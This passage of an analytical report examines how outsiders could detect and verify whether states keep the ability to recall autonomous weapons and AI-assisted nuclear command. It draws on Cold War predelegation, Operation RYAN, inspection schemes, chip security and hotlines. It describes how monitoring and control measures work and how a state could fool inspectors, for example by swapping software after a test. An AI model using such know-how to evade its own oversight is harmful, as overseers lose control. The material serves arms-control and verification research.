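Eisenhower worried about misuse and tightened the drafts himself. He thought that giving such authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". The authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president or his successor. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* contains an order to alert crews of manned retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. The arrangement was secret and delegated enormous power, but it kept a recall order wherever the technology allowed one, which it did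 not for ballistic missiles.

According to the record of a June 1958 meeting, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that the instructions delegating nuclear authority would leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even try to expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody. The government therefore had reason to hide the delegation from its allies as well as its enemy, a motive an analyst would miss by assuming that every secret is aimed at the adversary.

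The instructions stayed secret for decades. Burr identifies a 1983 academic article as perhaps the earliest published reference to them, about 24 years after Eisenhower approved them. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) provided documentary proof. The instructions themselves became public in 2001, with some passages still blacked out, apparently because they related to current war plans.

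The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that the released documents suggest Kennedy and Johnson continued Eisenhower's instructions. Unnamed sources told the newspaper in 1998 that some elements still existed, and the White House declined to comment. In December 2012 the National Security Archive published evidence of an American plan for a "full nuclear response" if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The response would have targeted both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental and regardless of who was responsible.

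### Operation RYAN

Each side hid its arrangements, so the other had to guess at them. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the Soviet security service, the KGB, announced a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The operation was called RYAN, a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". Much of what the public knows about it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence and copied his orders from Moscow.

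Under those orders, KGB officers were to count the lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings outside working hours, and to follow the movements of senior officials. They were to watch blood donation centres and report any rise in the price of blood, although British donors give blood for free. They were also to watch bankers and church leaders, whom Moscow expected the government to warn before a war.

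Most of these things also happen in quiet times. A budget dispute, for example, can keep ministry lights on at night. Combining many weak signs made false alarms more likely. If a list has 20 independent signs, and each appears by chance in 10% of ordinary weeks, at least one will appear in about 88% of those weeks. A headquarters that is told only about positive sightings will therefore receive an alarm almost every week.

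The officers also had an incentive to send alarming reports. According to Gordievsky, his colleagues in London did not believe an attack was coming. But Moscow had asked for worrying information, and an officer who sent none might look idle, so they passed on reports they doubted. Headquarters treated the reports as support for its fears and asked for more. A search for non-recallable AI could create the same loop if it rewarded analysts for every sign they found. Requiring analysts to also report the signs they looked for and did not find would help prevent this.

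Historians disagree about how close this came to causing a war. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Gordievsky claimed it caused alarm in Moscow, and an American intelligence review in 1990 took the danger seriously. The historian Simon Miles argues that there was no real war scare and that RYAN was still at an early stage in 1983. The National Security Archive (2014) describes a continuing debate over how significant the scare was and whether it existed at all.

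Hines's interview with Korobushin illustrates the difficulty, because Kataev was also present and the two men remembered the period differently. Kataev recalled that his department considered the early 1980s a "pre-wartime period" and organised night shifts so that somebody was always on duty. Korobushin thought the two sides had come closest to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Both may be right, since officials can fear an attack for years without believing that one has begun. Kataev's night shifts also show how badly the KGB's list could mislead. A Western spy who applied it in Moscow would have seen lights on late in the Central Committee building and might have reported a sign of Soviet attack, when the people inside feared an American one.

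### What nuclear states say about AI

Public statements about AI in nuclear command are short and general. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) found that every nuclear-armed state had made AI a priority, but that official sources gave little detail about its role in nuclear forces. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use, and Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no comparable public pledge by then.

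These promises mostly concern who starts a nuclear attack. Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, could satisfy a pledge of human control, because human leaders gave permission in advance to human officers in the bunker. The 2022 American wording also covers decisions to end nuclear use, but it does not promise that a president can stop every weapon already on its way. A useful pledge would specify which human must act, whether permission given in advance counts, and what the software does when that person cannot be reached.

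The public cannot tell whether the classified annex to NSPM-11 deals with nuclear command, and the annex's existence reveals very little. The memorandum's October 2024 predecessor also had a classified annex, so the government did not become more secretive in this respect. The government also disclosed that the annex exists, so members of Congress can ask for it. Eisenhower's instructions were much better hidden, because outsiders did not know there was a document to request.

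### When secrecy is informative

Nearly every government hides the details of its nuclear command, even where leaders keep firm control. If 95% of non-recallable command systems and 90% of ordinary ones are secret, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. Learning that a system is secret would then raise a 5% probability that it is non-recallable to only 5.3%. Secrecy about a system's very existence might be stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot observe it until someone discloses the system.

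A change from openness to secrecy is more informative because it can be compared with the state's own past behaviour. If 15% of states with non-recallable programmes stopped publishing rules they had once published, but only 3% of states with ordinary programmes did, the same calculation would give about 21%. The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine is not a change of this kind.

An analyst still has to check what else the state has published. In February 2023 the American declaration on military AI called on states to keep humans in control of actions critical to nuclear decisions. The November 2023 version, which other governments endorsed, left this out. But the American commitment remained in the 2022 posture review, and Biden repeated its central point with Xi a year after the deletion, so the deletion alone is weak evidence of a retreat from human control over nuclear weapons.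 The call was probably dropped for the same reason that the wording on deactivation was loosened in that version, which was that other governments had to agree to the text.

The omission would be harder to explain if a future posture review also dropped the commitment, officials stopped repeating it and the Pentagon refused to tell Congress whether it still applied. As with the Chinese procurement notices, analysts should check whether the government still publishes comparable material, such as warhead numbers or missile test results. A new administration may simply dislike its predecessor's wording, but it could easily say so without revealing anything about how the command system works.

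## What outside analysts and intelligence services can monitor

Three kinds of observer might look for a non-recallable programme. Open-source analysts use published documents, commercial satellite images and other people's examinations of wreckage. Intelligence services can also intercept signals, recruit informants and break into computers. Inspectors would visit bases and factories with the host state's consent, but no agreement on military AI provides for them yet. The nuclear precedents for such inspections are weakening. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

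### Rating the signs

The ratings below are judgements based on the cases described so far. The delay is the time between the state's action and when an observer could learn of it. For inspectors, it is counted from the start of a visit.

| Sign | Observer | What the observer can see | Delay | How easily a state can fake it | Bearing on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification for denied environments | Open-source analyst | Public notices and tenders | Weeks to months | Easily | Very weak |
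| | Intelligence service | Full specification, test results | Months | Less easily | Strong, if they cover recall |
| | Inspector | A test in which the link fails and returns | Days | With difficulty | Strong |
| Delegated authority | Open-source analyst | Published doctrine | Months to years | Easily | Weak |
| | Intelligence service | Orders, exercise traffic | Days to months | Less easily | Moderate |
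| | Inspector | Drills the host agrees to show | Days | Easily | Weak |
| Edge deployment | Open-source analyst | Reports on wreckage | Months, and mostly in wartime | With difficulty | Very weak, unless the receiver is missing |
| | Intelligence service | Captured devices, stolen designs | Weeks to months | With difficulty | Same |
| | Inspector | Devices opened on site | Days | With difficulty | Same |
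| Removed deactivation clause | Open-source analyst | Old and new public rules | Days after publication | Easily | Weak |
| | Intelligence service | Classified rules, training manuals | Months | Less easily | Moderate |
| | Inspector | Rules and manuals the host provides | Days | Easily | Moderate |
| Secrecy about command automation | Open-source analyst | A state that stops publishing | Months to years | Easily | Very weak |
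| | Intelligence service | Perhaps the hidden system | Years | Less easily | Strong, if it shows who can cancel an order |
| | Inspector | Only what the state declares | Perhaps never | Easily | Very weak |
| Vendor lock-out | Open-source analyst | Policies, court filings | Months | Less easily | Very weak |
| | Intelligence service | Contracts, names of those who hold the keys | Months | Less easily | Moderate |
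| | Inspector | A shutdown by the state's own staff | Days | With difficulty | Strong |

The ratings for how easily an indicator can be faked are based on the cost of faking it, which is low for documents and high for hardware. How much an indicator shows about whether a system can be recalled depends on how directly the observer can examine the abort function. An inspector who asks for a stop order to be issued can see whether the function works, while a public notice about jamming usually gives no information about it.

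The delays vary widely in practice, from about four months for the Ukrainian findings on the V2U to nearly 14 years for Perimeter.

Inspectors do worst against a hidden system because they can test only what they know about, so they would need a tip from someone else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own work.

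### How a service could show that recall works

To show that a state can recall a weapon, an intelligence service needs evidence that a commander sent a stop order, that the weapon received it, and that the weapon stopped because of the order. A drone that turns back may have done so because its timer ran out.

Armed forces rehearse the loss of communications, and an intelligence service that monitors such an exercise can learn how their weapons behave. It learns more when the link returns than while it is down, because recallable and non-recallable munitions may both keep flying without a link. If headquarters transmits a short coded message and a drone breaks off within ten seconds, the drone has probably obeyed an order.

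If a drone turned just after receiving a message on several flights, coincidence would be very unlikely. If it makes one turn at a random moment in a one-hour flight, the chance that the turn falls within the ten seconds after the message is 1 in 360. The chance of this happening on both of two flights is about 1 in 130,000. However, the message might have contained a new route rather than an order to abort, and a state that knew it was being watched could have programmed the turn in advance.

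Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a weapon sends to its engineers during a test. It could show when an abort command arrived and how the flight computer responded, which would make it the best evidence that a weapon received an order and obeyed it. The usual way to keep outsiders from reading telemetry is to encrypt it, so the 1991 START treaty largely banned the encryption of missile telemetry. No such ban covers drones. A small drone's signal may also be too weak for a distant antenna to pick up, and the production model may run different software from the one tested.

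Insiders can explain things that analysts cannot learn from signals. A test engineer would know whether recall had ever worked, and a crew member would know whether the unit had orders to switch the receiver off. A staff officer might know who could cancel an automated order. Their accounts still need checking. Korobushin and Surikov, for example, gave contradictory descriptions of Perimeter's trigger. An engineer may also know only one component and assume that the abort function is in a component someone else built.

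Access to a state's networks can provide manuals, source code and command logs. A log that records a stop order, its sender and its time is good evidence that someone sent the order. If a radar track from another source shows the weapon turning away just afterwards, the two together are close to proof that the weapon obeyed. Radar cannot track software that only passes or proposes orders, so an intelligence service would have to depend almost entirely on insiders and network access to monitor it.

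Breaking into a command network is dangerous because a state that discovers the intruder cannot tell whether they came to read the logs or to disable the system. It may respond by removing remote connections, including one that its own commanders would have used to recall the system.

Intelligence services can work without the other state's cooperation, but Baker and colleagues add that third parties find it hard to verify the services' claims. A service that published an intercepted stop order would also reveal that it could read the traffic, and the state would change its codes. The public is therefore unlikely to see the best evidence.

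### What domestic oversight reveals

A state's own auditors can question officials whom foreign analysts never meet. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, published a review of responsible AI at the Pentagon. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, a Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill led to the review, which included a survey of ten Pentagon organisations on ten selected projects.

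The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The Pentagon's 2021 guidance encourages such monitoring. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the guidance, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

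Recall depends on monitoring, because a commander will not stop a system until somebody notices that something is wrong. Even a system with a perfect abort function could keep misidentifying targets for hours if nobody were watching its results.

The survey is weak evidence that the Pentagon wants systems its commanders cannot stop. Some projects were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know the plans for deployment. GAO selected ten projects out of more than 300, so its results do not give a rate for the rest. Even in a random sample of ten, three such answers would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true share.

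GAO also found signs of neglect. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts as of February. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were still incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials said they had been busy with other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI.

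An office with seven vacancies is more likely to overlook a contractor who has left out a stop procedure. The vacancies therefore raise the risk that the Pentagon will accidentally lose the ability to recall its systems, but they are not evidence of intent. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but GAO had published its report only eight days earlier.

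The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though the secretary may add a classified annex. The requirement also covers "any successor directive", so it would still apply if the Pentagon replaced the current one.

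It is unclear whether the committees have received any such notices. A notice would identify a weapon for the committees to ask about, though it would not show that the weapon lacks recall, because a waiver leaves the deactivation procedures in force. The committees could then request the result of the weapon's last recall test, which would be much more useful than the waiver.

The new duty also helps analysts interpret the Pentagon's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet required senior review. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* suggests that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or any that did had received a waiver.

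The first explanation is plausible because the directive does not cover laboratory work, early prototypes or field experiments, and the most advanced American autonomous weapons were still at that stage in early 2023. If the Pentagon made the same statement now, the committees could check their files for recent waivers, but outside analysts would have to rely on a member of Congress to tell them.

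### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues examine how states could verify compliance with rules on AI that runs on thousands of high-end chips for several months. Inspectors would have to check that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that the state had no hidden data centres. A state that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so if inspectors had a 90% chance of catching it on three of the checks and a 30% chance on the fourth, its risk of detection would be 30%.

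The paper proposes six layers to avoid depending on one method. Each layer would cover all four checks. The third column below applies the layers to recall and does not come from the paper.

| Layer | How it works | Possible use for recall | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved system software and sign records of their work | Show which software a device runs | Attackers have often broken such features |
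| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Show that a command model stopped after an order | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use or heat, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Show that servers went quiet after an order | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
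| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately to inspectors | Reveal an instruction to disconnect receivers | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Check whether crews practise recall | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States use informants, intercepted signals and network access | Find systems the host has not declared | Third parties cannot easily check the results |

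Most of these layers would miss a small weapon. The V2U uses one cheap module, and a command model on a few hundred local servers would also fall below the paper's threshold. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that sensors and personnel-based methods are unlikely to be reliable at small scale.

Deleting an abort function is harder to detect through whistleblowers than building a large model, partly because fewer people need to be involved. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. Five engineers could delete an abort function, and on the same assumption the chance of a report would be only about 5%.

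Chip security and network taps might extend what inspectors can monitor. If a state encrypted every copy of a model so that only chips with the right security features could read it, it could put copies in many vehicles while inspectors kept track of where the model could run. Scher and Thiergart suggest a stricter arrangement, in which strong security keeps the model inside a data centre that inspectors watch closely. An army that expects to lose its communications could not accept this arrangement, because its vehicles would need their own copies.

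Some versions of chip security would let inspectors slow a state's chips by withholding the regular licences the chips need. A state has good reason to refuse this, since a rival could withhold the licences in a war, so refusing would not suggest that its own commanders lacked control. Baker and colleagues also describe a milder version in which the state would keep control because its own chips would issue the licences. The inspectors would learn about every licence but could not withhold any.

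### Demonstrating recall

Fujimoto and Benz explain that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens.

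Recall is easier to verify than most properties of an AI system, because a receiver is a physical part and a drone either breaks off or it doesn't. A demonstration could work like this:

1. Inspectors choose several drones at random from the stockpile, so that the host cannot prepare a special one.
2. The host removes the warheads and launches the drones over a test range.
3. The inspectors jam the link for a while, stop jamming, and request a recall at a moment they have not announced.
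4. The host's commander sends the order, and both sides measure how long each drone takes to break off.
5. The inspectors return at irregular intervals and test other drones.

If 10% of the drones in a large stockpile had no working receiver, a random sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The host would not have to disclose the abort code, because the inspectors need to see only the result. But their instruments could record the signal's frequency, which would help someone jam it later. To limit this risk, the host could test some receivers on a bench in a shielded room and let the inspectors bring only equipment that the host had checked.

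No demonstration can help with a weapon that has completely lost its communications link. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, warns that such weapons could continue fighting after leaders had agreed a ceasefire. Human forces did the same in the War of 1812, when they fought the Battle of New Orleans after the peace treaty was signed because the news travelled slowly. Inspectors would therefore have to test a drone's time limit as well as its receiver.

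A state can prove that it has a recall capability by using it, but it can hardly prove that it lacks one. Even if an inspector found no receiver in a hundred drones, the rest might have one. Horowitz and Scharre similarly doubt that an adversary would believe in a "dead hand" that no leader could stop. This makes recall a convenient subject for an agreement, since a state that wants to reassure others can demonstrate it.

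### Confidence-building and records of use

States could begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of accidental war through openness and communication. CNAS proposes an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the naval agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. A rival can watch how a drone behaves even though it cannot read the drone's software. The agreement could include a hotline for asking about particular encounters.

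A hotline could provide evidence, without inspectors, that a state can recall its autonomous systems. Suppose a navy calls to complain about an uncrewed boat, and the boat turns away two minutes later. It might have been due to turn anyway, but if this happens often, the owner can evidently reach its boats. The navy would learn nothing about what the boats would do in a war, when the owner might have given them different orders.

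CNAS also considers lights, paint or radio signals that would indicate how autonomous a system is, but accepts that states would need strong reasons to use these markings honestly. A light that meant "recallable" would be very easy to fake, so it would give an analyst little evidence. Another proposal is for states to publish how they test military AI without revealing the results for each weapon. A state could announce, for example, that it tests recall under jamming before it fields any drone, but rivals could copy the methods and build more reliable weapons.

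None of these measures works well without some shared interest in avoiding accidents. CNAS notes that Chinese and American ships and aircraft kept having dangerous encounters after the two countries signed agreements in 1998 and 2014 on military encounters.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that states keep tamper-proof records of how they use their weapons, so that investigators could later check whether a human had controlled an attack. The state would keep each record secret but deposit its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole record, with an international body on the same day. In a dispute, the state would hand over the record and the body would recalculate the fingerprint, which would differ if even one character had been changed.

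To cover recall, the record would have to include every stop order, when it was sent and what the weapon did next. The fingerprint can reveal later changes to the record, but it cannot show that the original was true. A state could also leave out an attack. Investigators would need radar tracks or wreckage to check the entries. A drone with no communications link could not send its part of the record home. These records would be most useful after an accident, when a state wanted to prove that it had tried to stop an attack.

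### When software changes after an inspection

The strongest practical objection to inspections is that software is easy to replace. A drone that obeys a stop order during an inspection can ignore one the next day after a software update. Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent or detect this.

Secure boot checks the digital signature on a chip's system software when the chip starts, and blocks any software that hasn't been approved. The manufacturer usually gives that approval, but Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer the authority to an inspector. No army would let a rival approve all its software, especially in a war where drones change every few months. A more acceptable arrangement would freeze only a small module that handles the abort order and the time limit. The state could then freely update navigation and target recognition, provided those programs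 could not override the module.

Scher and Thiergart describe how secure hardware could also help inspectors confirm that the model a state deploys is the one they evaluated. The device would calculate a fingerprint of its software and sign it with a key that the owner could not read. Inspectors would compare this fingerprint with the one from the original test.

Both methods work only if a determined state cannot break the hardware they rely on. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government, and that most verification methods need years of further research. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own security technologies of this kind and those of its competitor AMD.

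A physical cut-off would avoid much of this problem. Engineers could connect the abort receiver and a timer directly to the motor's power supply, so that no program could override them, and inspectors could seal the housing. To remove the cut-off, technicians would have to open every drone. At half an hour each, 10,000 drones would take 5,000 hours, or ten days for 50 technicians working ten hours a day. Ten days is short, but a software update could reach the same drones overnight. Removing the cut-offs would also involve more people who might disclose the work.

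None of these proposals deals with the outbreak of a war, when the inspectors would leave and the state could break the seals and install whatever software it wanted. Inspections can give other governments good evidence about a force in peacetime and some warning if the state begins to convert it, but they cannot guarantee that the force will obey a recall order months later.

### The bias toward states that publish

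Most of the documents that analysts can examine come from countries that publish a lot, and a country that doesn't publish its audits doesn't reveal the problems that audits find. The American directive, the Anthropic lawsuit and the GAO survey all produced possible warning signs because outsiders could read about them. Britain also publishes reports on how its armed forces manage AI, such as the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

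An open state can look far more dangerous than a secretive one with identical AI programmes, because analysts can see more of its warning signs. Suppose that two states each have 100 military AI programmes, five of them non-recallable. As in the earlier illustration, a specification with no recall and no time limit appears in 60% of the non-recallable programmes and 3% of the ordinary ones, so each state has about six such specifications. The open state publishes 80 of its 100 specifications and the secretive state publishes five. If both choose at random which to publish, an analyst will find about five warning signs in the open state and, with a probability of about 74%, none in the secretive one.

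Analysts can correct part of this error by dividing the number of signs by the number of documents they have read. In the example, this gives an expected rate of about 6% for both states. But a real government does not choose at random which documents to publish, and a secretive one is likely to publish its most harmless specifications. Finding no signs in only five documents is therefore little reassurance.

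If analysts treat every published waiver or critical audit as a sign of danger, the bias also gives officials a reason to publish less. Analysts should give a state some credit for letting auditors report bad news, because a government hiding a non-recallable programme would take a risk by letting them look. The credit should be modest, since the auditors may never have seen the secret programmes.

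Agreements can similarly favor secretive states. CNAS observes that democracies are often more likely to comply with the agreements they sign, partly because their bureaucracies check compliance. If an agreement relied on voluntary declarations, open states might accept real limits while secretive ones only claimed to. Random tests of actual weapons would reduce that advantage because every state would have to provide the same evidence.

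Wreckage also reduces the bias toward states that publish more, since an enemy can open a captured drone whatever its owner discloses. The clearest public evidence of AI weapons without a recall link comes from Russia, which has released no rule or contract showing that it wanted them. However, wreckage comes mainly from countries at war. China has not fought a major war with its new drones, so analysts have no large collection of captured Chinese weapons, and they also lack China's detailed rules.
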